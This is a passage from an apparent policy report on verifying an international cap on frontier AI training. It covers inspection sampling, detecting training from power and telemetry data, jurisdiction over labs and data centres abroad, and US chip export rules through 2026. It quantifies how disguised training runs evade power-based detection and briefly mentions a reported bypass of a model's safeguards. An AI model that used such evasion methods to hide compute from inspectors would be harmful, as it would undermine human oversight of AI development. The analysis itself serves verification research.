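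*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version of this check, in which a customer chooses parts of a fine-tuning or inference job for secure hardware to repeat. This can show the customer that the job ran correctly, but an inspector also needs to know that the data centre ran nothing else.

To fill that gap, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared jobs accounted for all this traffic. Baker and colleagues also propose reading the traffic between machines inside the site. A device on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Both ideas still need working equipment that the state and the inspectors trust.

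### How many racks to check

Suppose a state has altered 5 per cent of the racks in its data centres so that they no longer keep proper records. If inspectors check 60 racks at random, the chance that all of them are unaltered is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered rack. This is true whether the state has 2,000 racks or 200,000.

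The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose at random from a complete list, that the state cannot restore a rack before they arrive, and that they recognise every altered rack they examine. If they recognised only half of the altered racks they examined, 60 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognised all of them but the state had altered 1 per cent of its racks instead of 5, the chance would be 45 per cent, and the inspectors would need 299 checks to raise it to 95 per cent. The checks would miss any rack at an undeclared site, because it would not be on the list.

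Shavit's formula also allows for the chance that a chip took part in a forbidden run without saving a copy of the weights. Suppose the run uses a share q of the state's chips, each chip saves f copies a day on average, and inspectors return every t days. If the run lasts for one inspection period, the number of checks needed to catch it with probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − q(1 − e^(−ft))].

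If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, a chip used throughout the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding evidence. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a run that uses 5 per cent of the chips, inspectors would need to check 62 chips, compared with 59 if every chip used in the run held evidence.

A lower compute threshold requires many more checks and inspectors. Shavit calculates that inspectors checking 100,000 H100s would need about 60 checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 3,000 for a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The same formula gives about 2,300 inspectors for the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the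 MIRI draft. These figures cover only runs at least twice the size of the limit, so catching smaller breaches would take more inspectors.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors might be able to detect training from power readings, without access to any code. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second, whereas inference produces no such regular pattern.

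*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests this on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Power readings separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, an improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training, even though the detector's own training data did not include the disguise being tested.

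Inspectors are unlikely to get a fast sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore simulates a single power meter for a whole site. The meter catches at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations. The most effective of the eight disguises tested hides training in up to 73 per cent of such observations. Over a full day, however, the meter catches at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, and they need 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

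These results are promising, but they come from simulated power readings, and other machines with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The one-day test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so with 1,000 monitored sites, inspectors would have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

Another method detects training from readings that a chip reports about itself. Kimpson and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for this method, falling to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest disguised jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses more than 100 hours of such readings, including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. But an owner who controls the chip may also be able to falsify the readings.

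Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Producing the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training, and it can take up much of the computing. A site could therefore appear to be mostly serving users while it was improving a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulate ordinary training, fine-tuning and inference, but not reinforcement learning's mixture of the two.

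Records of the weights would be better evidence than power readings in this case. Weights stay the same when a model only answers questions, but reinforcement learning changes them. If copies saved over a month showed repeated changes, the owner would have to explain them. Inspectors would also need to know where the answers went, because one site could produce answers used to train a model at another. The pledge should say whether the computing used to produce those answers counts towards the limit.

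Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and found that different calculations use very different amounts of energy. If inspectors had only power readings, an owner could hide computing equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions were in place, the upper limit on hidden computing could fall to 5.9 per cent.

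### Making large runs impractical

Inspectors would depend less on recognising training if large groups of the state's chips could not train models efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest a version of the networking limits in Belfield's plan, with slow connections between pods of, for example, 128 chips. Text could pass in and out of a pod easily, but ordinary large-scale training exchanges much more data, which would take too long. Inspectors could check the cables through visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

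This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but Scher and Thiergart describe it as a proposal, and it might slow permitted work with images or video. It also suits a high compute limit better than a low one. At the faster speed the MIRI drafters assume, one pod of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 90 days to reach 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning could also make the measure less effective, because producing text answers requires little communication between pods.

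Inspectors could also use security features built into the chips. Some chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them run only approved system software, and confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot test of AI models with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined government. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. If inspectors had to replace insecure chips, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

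A cheaper option is to put a separate security processor beside each existing chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which the processor keeps records of training inside a sealed case and erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. If these methods left too much doubt, inspectors could ask the state to switch chips off and check that they stayed off. That would be reliable, but the state would lose the permitted services it had wanted the chips for.

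### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who build or run a forbidden project may reveal it, deliberately or by mistake. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government might struggle to keep that many people quiet. Fewer people would know about the project if it used a small, carefully chosen team or if AI systems did more of the work.

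Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that requesting one does not mark someone as a whistleblower. The agency could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Other fields already use interviews and whistleblower schemes, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But nobody has shown how well these methods would work against a government hiding AI training. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on countries with stronger ones, which might have their own reasons to accuse a rival.

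### Protecting secrets during inspections

The checks that give inspectors the most information about a training run also expose the most secrets. A full transcript contains a company's code, data and model weights, and one from a military run might show what the armed forces were planning. A government might also fear that foreign monitoring devices contained hidden tools for spying or sabotage.

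Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspectors provide and guard its chips so that the state cannot fake a result. The state controls what information leaves the building, so the inspectors might learn only whether a run complied. The two sides would use monitoring devices with a simple design that both had examined, and would take apart a random sample to look for changes.

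A yes-or-no answer protects secrets but may not settle a suspicious case. Human inspectors could ask follow-up questions, but they would learn more and remember it, so Harack and colleagues consider physically isolating inspectors who volunteer for such work. AI inspectors could have their memories erased afterwards, but both sides would first have to trust the AI. The state could also limit staff interviews to agreed topics.

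Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A state might likewise disclose the location of a military data centre but refuse to show what the centre ran. The agency would then have to rely on power readings and limits on connections, which would leave more computing unexplained than re-running the work would.

### How much computing could stay hidden

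Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to hide its data centres, inspectors could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The chips probably belong to many owners, so a single cluster of that size is very unlikely.

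The table compares these estimates with the proposed limits, assuming each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. For the known site, it applies the A100 results to 100,000 H100s and treats the hidden computing as if it ran on a separate group of chips.

| Computing that might stay hidden | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known site, best case: 5,900 chips | 2 days | 20 days | 196 days | 5.4 years |
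| Known site, power readings alone: 41,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 28 days | 282 days |
| Hidden site: 10,000 chips | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Hidden site: 100,000 chips | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because only the larger hidden site could break it within a few months. They could not yet be very confident of enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but even 1,000 H100s would reach about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, eight times the limit.

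Better evidence could change this judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 detectable chips on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Governments could test detection by hiding clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and asking a separate team to find them. At a real data centre, one team could hide training runs, including reinforcement learning, while another tried to detect them and estimate their size. Security experts should also try to pass off false transcripts as genuine.

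The most useful test of chip tracking would be to pick serial numbers at random from manufacturers' sales records and try to find those chips. If inspectors picked 300 chips and found them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the world's chips were missing, but 1 per cent is about 200,000 chips. To be equally confident that fewer than 10,000 were missing, they would have to find every chip in a sample of about 6,000.

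## Laboratories and data centres abroad: territory or nationality

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run still have to establish which state broke its promise. Suppose a laboratory incorporated and based in Britain belongs to a Canadian company. Its engineers in London use a data centre in Malaysia to train a model for a customer in Brazil. The run exceeds the agreed limit, and all four states have made the same renunciation pledge. Which of them is in breach depends on what puts someone under a state's authority.

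| What decides responsibility | State in breach |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Malaysia |
| Where the engineers work | Britain |
| Where the company is incorporated | Britain |
| Who owns or controls the company | Canada |
| Nationality of the engineers | Every state whose citizens took part |
| Where the customer is based | Brazil |

If only Canada had made the pledge, the run would be a breach under the ownership rule but not under most of the others.

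### Where a state's authority comes from

International law gives a state its widest authority over its own territory. When an act crosses a border, states commonly claim authority over it if it began or took effect on their territory. The engineers gave their commands in London and the chips did the calculations in Malaysia, so the UK and Malaysia could each treat the run as having happened on its own territory.

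A state may also pass laws for its citizens wherever they are. Companies have a nationality too, normally that of the state where they are incorporated. In 1970 the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim over Spain's treatment of Barcelona Traction, which supplied electricity in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders, because the company was incorporated in Canada. Ownership and control are a more disputed basis for authority. Governments rely on them, especially for sanctions, but other governments often object.

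A state's power to make laws for people abroad does not include the power to enforce them there. Britain could make it a crime for its citizens to train a forbidden model in Malaysia, but British police could not enter the data centre without Malaysia's consent.

### What existing treaties cover

Treaties usually combine several of these bases. The phrase "under its control anywhere", which extends nuclear safeguards beyond a state's territory and jurisdiction, would cover a data centre that a government ran abroad. It would less clearly cover one run by a private company, because the state itself must have control.

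The IAEA's model safeguards agreement also makes an exporting state responsible for nuclear material until the receiving state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. The same rule would work for a shipment of chips, but not for a company that rents computing power across a border, because nothing is shipped.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals more directly with private conduct. Under Article VII, each party must forbid people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, to do what the convention forbids the state to do. It must enforce this ban through criminal law and extend that law to its nationals anywhere in the world, but this extension covers only individuals, not companies. A similar AI clause would require Britain to make it a crime for a British engineer to run the training in Malaysia, but would not require it to punish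 the laboratory for work done abroad.

The MIRI draft relies mainly on jurisdiction. The earlier version, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the training limit. The draft does not define jurisdiction, and it has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on nationals abroad. Britain could therefore argue that a British company's training run in Malaysia was Malaysia's responsibility. This would matter a great deal if a state with many chips stayed out, but little if all such states joined, because some member would then be responsible for every large data centre.

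### The American headquarters test

An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it after Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips began renting time on them elsewhere. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

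Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters there. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

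The set amount is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of chip processing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, these 758 chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days but would take about 52 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

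Operators have to add up the computing power of data centres that work together, so they cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one system between several sites. The rule also applies when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a company from a listed one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In the example, the Malaysian data centre's chip supplier could need a licence if either the Canadian parent or the Brazilian customer were Chinese.

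A supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including how it checks who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. A renunciation pledge that copied the test would need a separate rule for data centres at home.

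A data centre that starts serving listed companies after its chips have arrived also needs permission. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if nobody moves them.

The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority to license computing power as a service. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but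 it has not become law. BIS's authority over shipments of chips is much better established.

BIS claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence to supply chips to a data centre if a listed company used more than half its computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past remote access "contestable". The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that data centres could legally serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance until the new rule. The drafters of a pledge could avoid a similar dispute by stating from the start whether it covers rented computing power.

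### A laboratory in London and a data centre in Abu Dhabi

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to Alphabet, an American company with data centres in many countries. If Britain's pledge covered only chips on its territory, the laboratory's engineers could keep running frontier training from London on chips elsewhere. A pledge that classified companies only by their ultimate parent would not cover the laboratory, because its parent is American. Under section 744.24, a company's nationality can come from its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's, so the laboratory would count as both British and American.

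Britain would then have to forbid work that the United States might allow. Alphabet could move the work to California, along with any staff willing to go. If it did, Britain would have kept its promise but lost much of its leading AI laboratory, and the training would continue in the United States.

Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If the United Arab Emirates made a pledge that covered all activity on its territory, OpenAI could not train a forbidden model there. If the pledge covered only Emirati nationals and companies, it would bind G42 but not OpenAI, and the country could keep its pledge while hosting some of the world's largest training runs.

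The United States would have a say whether the regime applied by territory or by nationality. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates unless every organisation in the transaction is preapproved. WilmerHale adds that section 744.24 makes no exception for data centres operated by American companies.

### Moving to a state outside the agreement

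A pledge based only on where a company is incorporated would be easy to avoid, because reincorporating in a state that has not made the pledge is mostly paperwork. Moving a real headquarters is harder, and changing who controls the company is harder still. National Law Review reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants data centres to check both ownership and control so that companies cannot escape "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

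That check is meant to catch companies that hide a Chinese parent. A company leaving Britain to escape a British pledge would be a slightly different problem, because its new headquarters might be genuine. Britain could keep applying the pledge for several years after the company left, or for as long as its engineers worked in Britain. The second rule would be easier to enforce, since the engineers would still be under the jurisdiction of British courts.

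Moving chips takes longer and is easier to see. The draft published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and lets inspectors watch it. But a company could leave its chips behind and use others that were already outside the agreement. A regime without the United States could not prevent this, because most AI computing power is located there.

### Renting computing power

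Renting chips abroad is easier for a company than moving there, because it keeps its headquarters, staff and legal home. If the chips are in a member state, the simplest remedy is to make that state responsible for every run on its territory, whoever ordered it. Inspectors could then apply the same limit to local and foreign customers. If the chips are in a non-member state, the company's home state would have to forbid the company from renting them for a run above the limit.

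A limit on rented computing power should be an amount, not a percentage. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. If shares of business matched shares of computing power, an operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers. That is about 65 times the threshold in section 744.24 and enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in under ten months. The 50 per cent test that BIS reads into its 2023 rule has the same weakness.

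Even a fixed amount leaves room for evasion. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Using all 7,000 chips for one training run might link the data centres under the American rule, but each operator would see only its own share. A pledge would have to require the customer to report its total use, and inspectors would need to compare the operators' records.

Sales records can also make it hard to tell where chips are. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Sellers had billed customers in Singapore and sent most of the chips elsewhere. A territorial rule should therefore be based on where the chips run.

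### Staff who move abroad

Engineers can take their expertise to a non-member state without taking chips or code. A clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would make it a crime to use that expertise for a forbidden training run abroad, but only for citizens of member states. A Chinese engineer who had spent ten years at a laboratory in Paris could go home and train frontier models without breaking French law.

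The clause would be harsh on some of the people it covered. If France made the pledge and the United States did not, a French researcher in California would break French law by doing an ordinary job that is legal there. France would probably be unable to extradite the researcher, because extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. It could only wait for the researcher to come home, and the risk of arrest might persuade some researchers to stay away for good or change citizenship. The problem is smaller for chemical weapons because almost every state has banned them.

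The MIRI draft would track where certain researchers work instead of prosecuting them for what they do abroad. The notes to the earlier version suggest that states could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Even then, people outside the regime could not necessarily be prosecuted, because the International Criminal Court normally has authority only over crimes committed on its members' territory or by their nationals, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

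A narrower rule would bar a small number of people with critical expertise, whatever their citizenship, from joining forbidden projects for a few years after leaving their jobs. They could agree to this in their employment contracts in return for pay. The contracts would be hard to enforce in a country that wanted to recruit them, but this rule would intrude less on everyone else.

### What the remedies cost in sovereignty

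Making each state responsible for the chips on its own territory interferes least with other states. The host accepts inspectors and may lose foreign customers, but it enforces its own law and can cooperate with outsiders without giving up that authority. HeadTopics reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials carry out checks there. Singapore had already allowed such a check at the company Megaspeed in June 2025. American and Singaporean authorities were still investigating the company in November 2026, so an occasional visit cannot replace continuous monitoring.

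Controlling companies and citizens abroad is harder, because two governments may give the same company opposite orders. In June 1982, the United States extended its ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver the equipment anyway, and the United States lifted the ban that November. Google DeepMind could face a similar conflict if British and American authorities disagreed about a training run. A treaty would reduce this risk between members, since they would all have agreed to the same rule.

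A headquarters test enforced through chip suppliers can work without the host's agreement, but only for as long as buyers need those suppliers' chips. This makes it useful against non-members, though the host then has to follow a rule that another government wrote. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, accepted this in November, saying "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade and technology cooperation with other countries, VOA reports.

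The most intrusive remedy is to act inside a non-member's territory. The earlier version of the MIRI draft would authorise members to sabotage or destroy AI hardware there as a last resort. The non-member would not have agreed to the treaty and might regard the operation as an act of war.

A pledge could achieve most of its purpose with the first two remedies. The state where the chips are would have to stop a forbidden run, and the company's home state would have to punish the company for ordering it. Each duty would apply whether or not the other state had acted. In the opening example, Malaysia would shut the run down and Britain would prosecute the laboratory. Canada would also have to forbid the parent company to pay for such runs, because otherwise the parent could set up another laboratory in a country outside the agreement.

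## American chip rules of 2025 and 2026 as a test of access for restraint

A state that accepted these duties would expect chips and models in return, and its access to most of them would depend on American export rules. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government announced a worldwide system for rationing AI chips, abandoned it, negotiated separate deals, cut foreigners off from two frontier models and issued a different chip rule. It never asked another government to renounce frontier AI, so these events test the exchange of access for restraint only indirectly. But they show what other governments would do for American chips and how long American terms lasted.

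### Three groups of countries

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule was meant to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips, according to the official notice, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply.

BIS (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but set different terms for three groups of countries. The favoured group had 18 members: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten countries of the European Union. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them. BIS would normally refuse licences for the least favoured group, which consisted of Macau and the countries under American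 arms embargoes.

Every other country was in the middle group. BIS would normally approve sales to a middle-group country until their total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would refuse sales after that. Because the cap counted processing power, a country that bought faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them.

A middle-group government could double its cap by giving Washington assurances. According to the White House, the government had to align its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with American ones.

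The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly double the compute of the most advanced models at the time, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS would normally refuse to let these weights go to companies based outside the United States and the 18 allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model that took less compute than a developer would need to match the best open one, so the limit could rise above 10²⁶ FLOP but not fall below it.

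This control also covered models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in Brazil would have needed an American licence even to pass the weights to another Brazilian company.

### How far the cap worked as a promise not to train

No government in any group had to promise not to train frontier models. A government that offered this promise would have received no extra chips for it, because the assurances that doubled the cap concerned other matters.

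The cap was a poor substitute for a pledge because it would have kept a country behind the frontier without keeping its training runs below any fixed limit. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 50,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, but they would need four years to match the largest training run of 2026.

It also left out many of the chips a country could import. A single buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and without their being counted, so thirty unrelated buyers could together have imported another 50,000 a year. Chips belonging to companies that BIS had approved in advance did not count either.

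A company approved for one country could have brought in up to about 320,000 H100s by 2027, over six times the cap. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could instead have applied for worldwide approval, which would have let them put up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one country outside the favoured group, and up to 25 per cent in all such countries combined. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

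In return for these larger allocations, the companies had to accept a limit on training. Without permission from BIS, an approved company could not train a controlled model outside the United States and the 18 allies, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company based elsewhere. An approved company could still run models for customers anywhere, and it could fine-tune a controlled model with up to a quarter of the compute used to train it. For a model the size of Grok 4, that would be 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the limit for training a new model.

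This is probably the closest that American policy has come to exchanging access for restraint, and it included some ways to check compliance. Approved companies had to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. A company approved for one country had to show that it could prove its chips had not left that country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. A company from the middle group also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington, and it could lose its status if either government ended it.

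The White House said worldwide approval was meant to let trusted companies expand while "keeping frontier training at home". A middle-group country could thus have hosted several hundred thousand chips whose owners had promised not to use them for frontier training. Its government would have made no such promise and could still have supported a frontier project on the chips under its cap. The rule never reached the stage at which anyone had to choose between access to chips and frontier training.

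### The reversal of May 2025

The countries that faced caps strongly opposed the rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The list of allies left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Austria. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that EU countries should be able to buy American AI chips without limits and were not a security risk.

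American companies objected too. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that "they couldn't necessarily count on us".

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. BIS said the rule burdened industry and damaged relations with countries reduced to "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) adds that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule while formal repeal was pending. The older controls on chips for China and most of the Middle East stayed in force.

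BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presented the caps as a "three-year roadmap" that would give industry predictability, but the roadmap lasted only four months. It would have gone no further than 2027 anyway, because BIS had declined to set caps for later years. American export control law calls for rules that are both "predictable" and flexible enough to change with circumstances, but in practice flexibility has taken precedence.

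The reversal benefited most capped countries by removing their limits. But it would have been awkward for any government that had already changed its laws to double its cap, because its neighbours would have received better terms without changing theirs. A state that gave up frontier training in return for an agreed number of chips would run the same risk.

### Separate deals and a new rule

The Trump administration planned to negotiate chip sales country by country instead of using fixed caps. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that the change coincided with Trump's visit to the Middle East, and that Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia within hours. During the same trip, the United Arab Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

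In these deals, the United States gave access to chips in return for money and safeguards against smuggling. The Emirates did not promise to forgo frontier training, though its planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would be large enough for it. The US government evidently cared more about who else might get the chips and where the investment went than about what the buyer trained.

The administration withdrew a draft replacement rule in March 2026 and did not issue a final one until November. The new rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which "has never been enforced", according to the text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight explain that the new rule also ended the control on model weights and the system of approved data centre companies. The company-level limit on training was therefore gone before it took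 effect.

Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already required licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule extended this requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted American companies there that report to BIS. These countries were added because of the risk that chips would end up in China. The same concern led to section 744.24, the new control on data centres with Chinese customers. The United Arab Emirates got separate terms, with an exception for preapproved parties.

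The table shows what these changes meant for a local buyer with no Chinese owners or customers.

| Buyer's country | Announced in January 2025, never enforced | From May 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No cap, after signing a certificate | No licence | No licence |
| Poland | Cap of about 50,000 H100s | No licence | No licence |
| Brazil or Malaysia | Cap of about 50,000 H100s | No licence | Licence |
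| United Arab Emirates | Cap of about 50,000 H100s | Licence | Licence, unless every party is preapproved |

A Brazilian planner who began a three-year project in January 2025 would have faced all three sets of terms before the end of the second year. More countries could need licences later. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add countries without a vote in Congress, after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

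Sudden changes also affected close partners. Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of authorisation under the November rule. Those that did not already have the other kind faced immediate disruption when manufacturers tried to ship their chips.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. A foreign government negotiating with one department would have reason to ask whether another could overturn the result.

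### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest case of a supplier withdrawing access involved AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to vetted users such as government cyber defenders. Three days after the launch, foreign customers lost access to both.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued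 the directive.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Export controls did lead to the shutdown, as reported, but the reports can wrongly suggest that a standing rule barred foreigners from using frontier models. The government instead wrote an order specific to these two, which The National Law Review describes as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

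The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was greater than Anthropic believed.

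Customers had almost no time to prepare. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and programs that called the model stopped working. Users could switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. British minister Kanishka Narayan said the interruption had affected customers in Britain and the United States and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

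The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and a good substitute was available throughout. A state that had renounced frontier training would still find it worrying that the order came without warning, made no exception for allies, and was unrelated to anything foreign users had done.

Written terms would not have helped much. The AI Diffusion Rule had expressly allowed approved companies to offer customers abroad access to models over the internet, and provided that BIS would restrict such access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. By June 2026 that rule was no longer in use, and nothing comparable had replaced it. Anthropic had also spent weeks before the launch testing its safeguards with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, but this cooperation did not protect the model.

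### Strong leverage on short-lived terms

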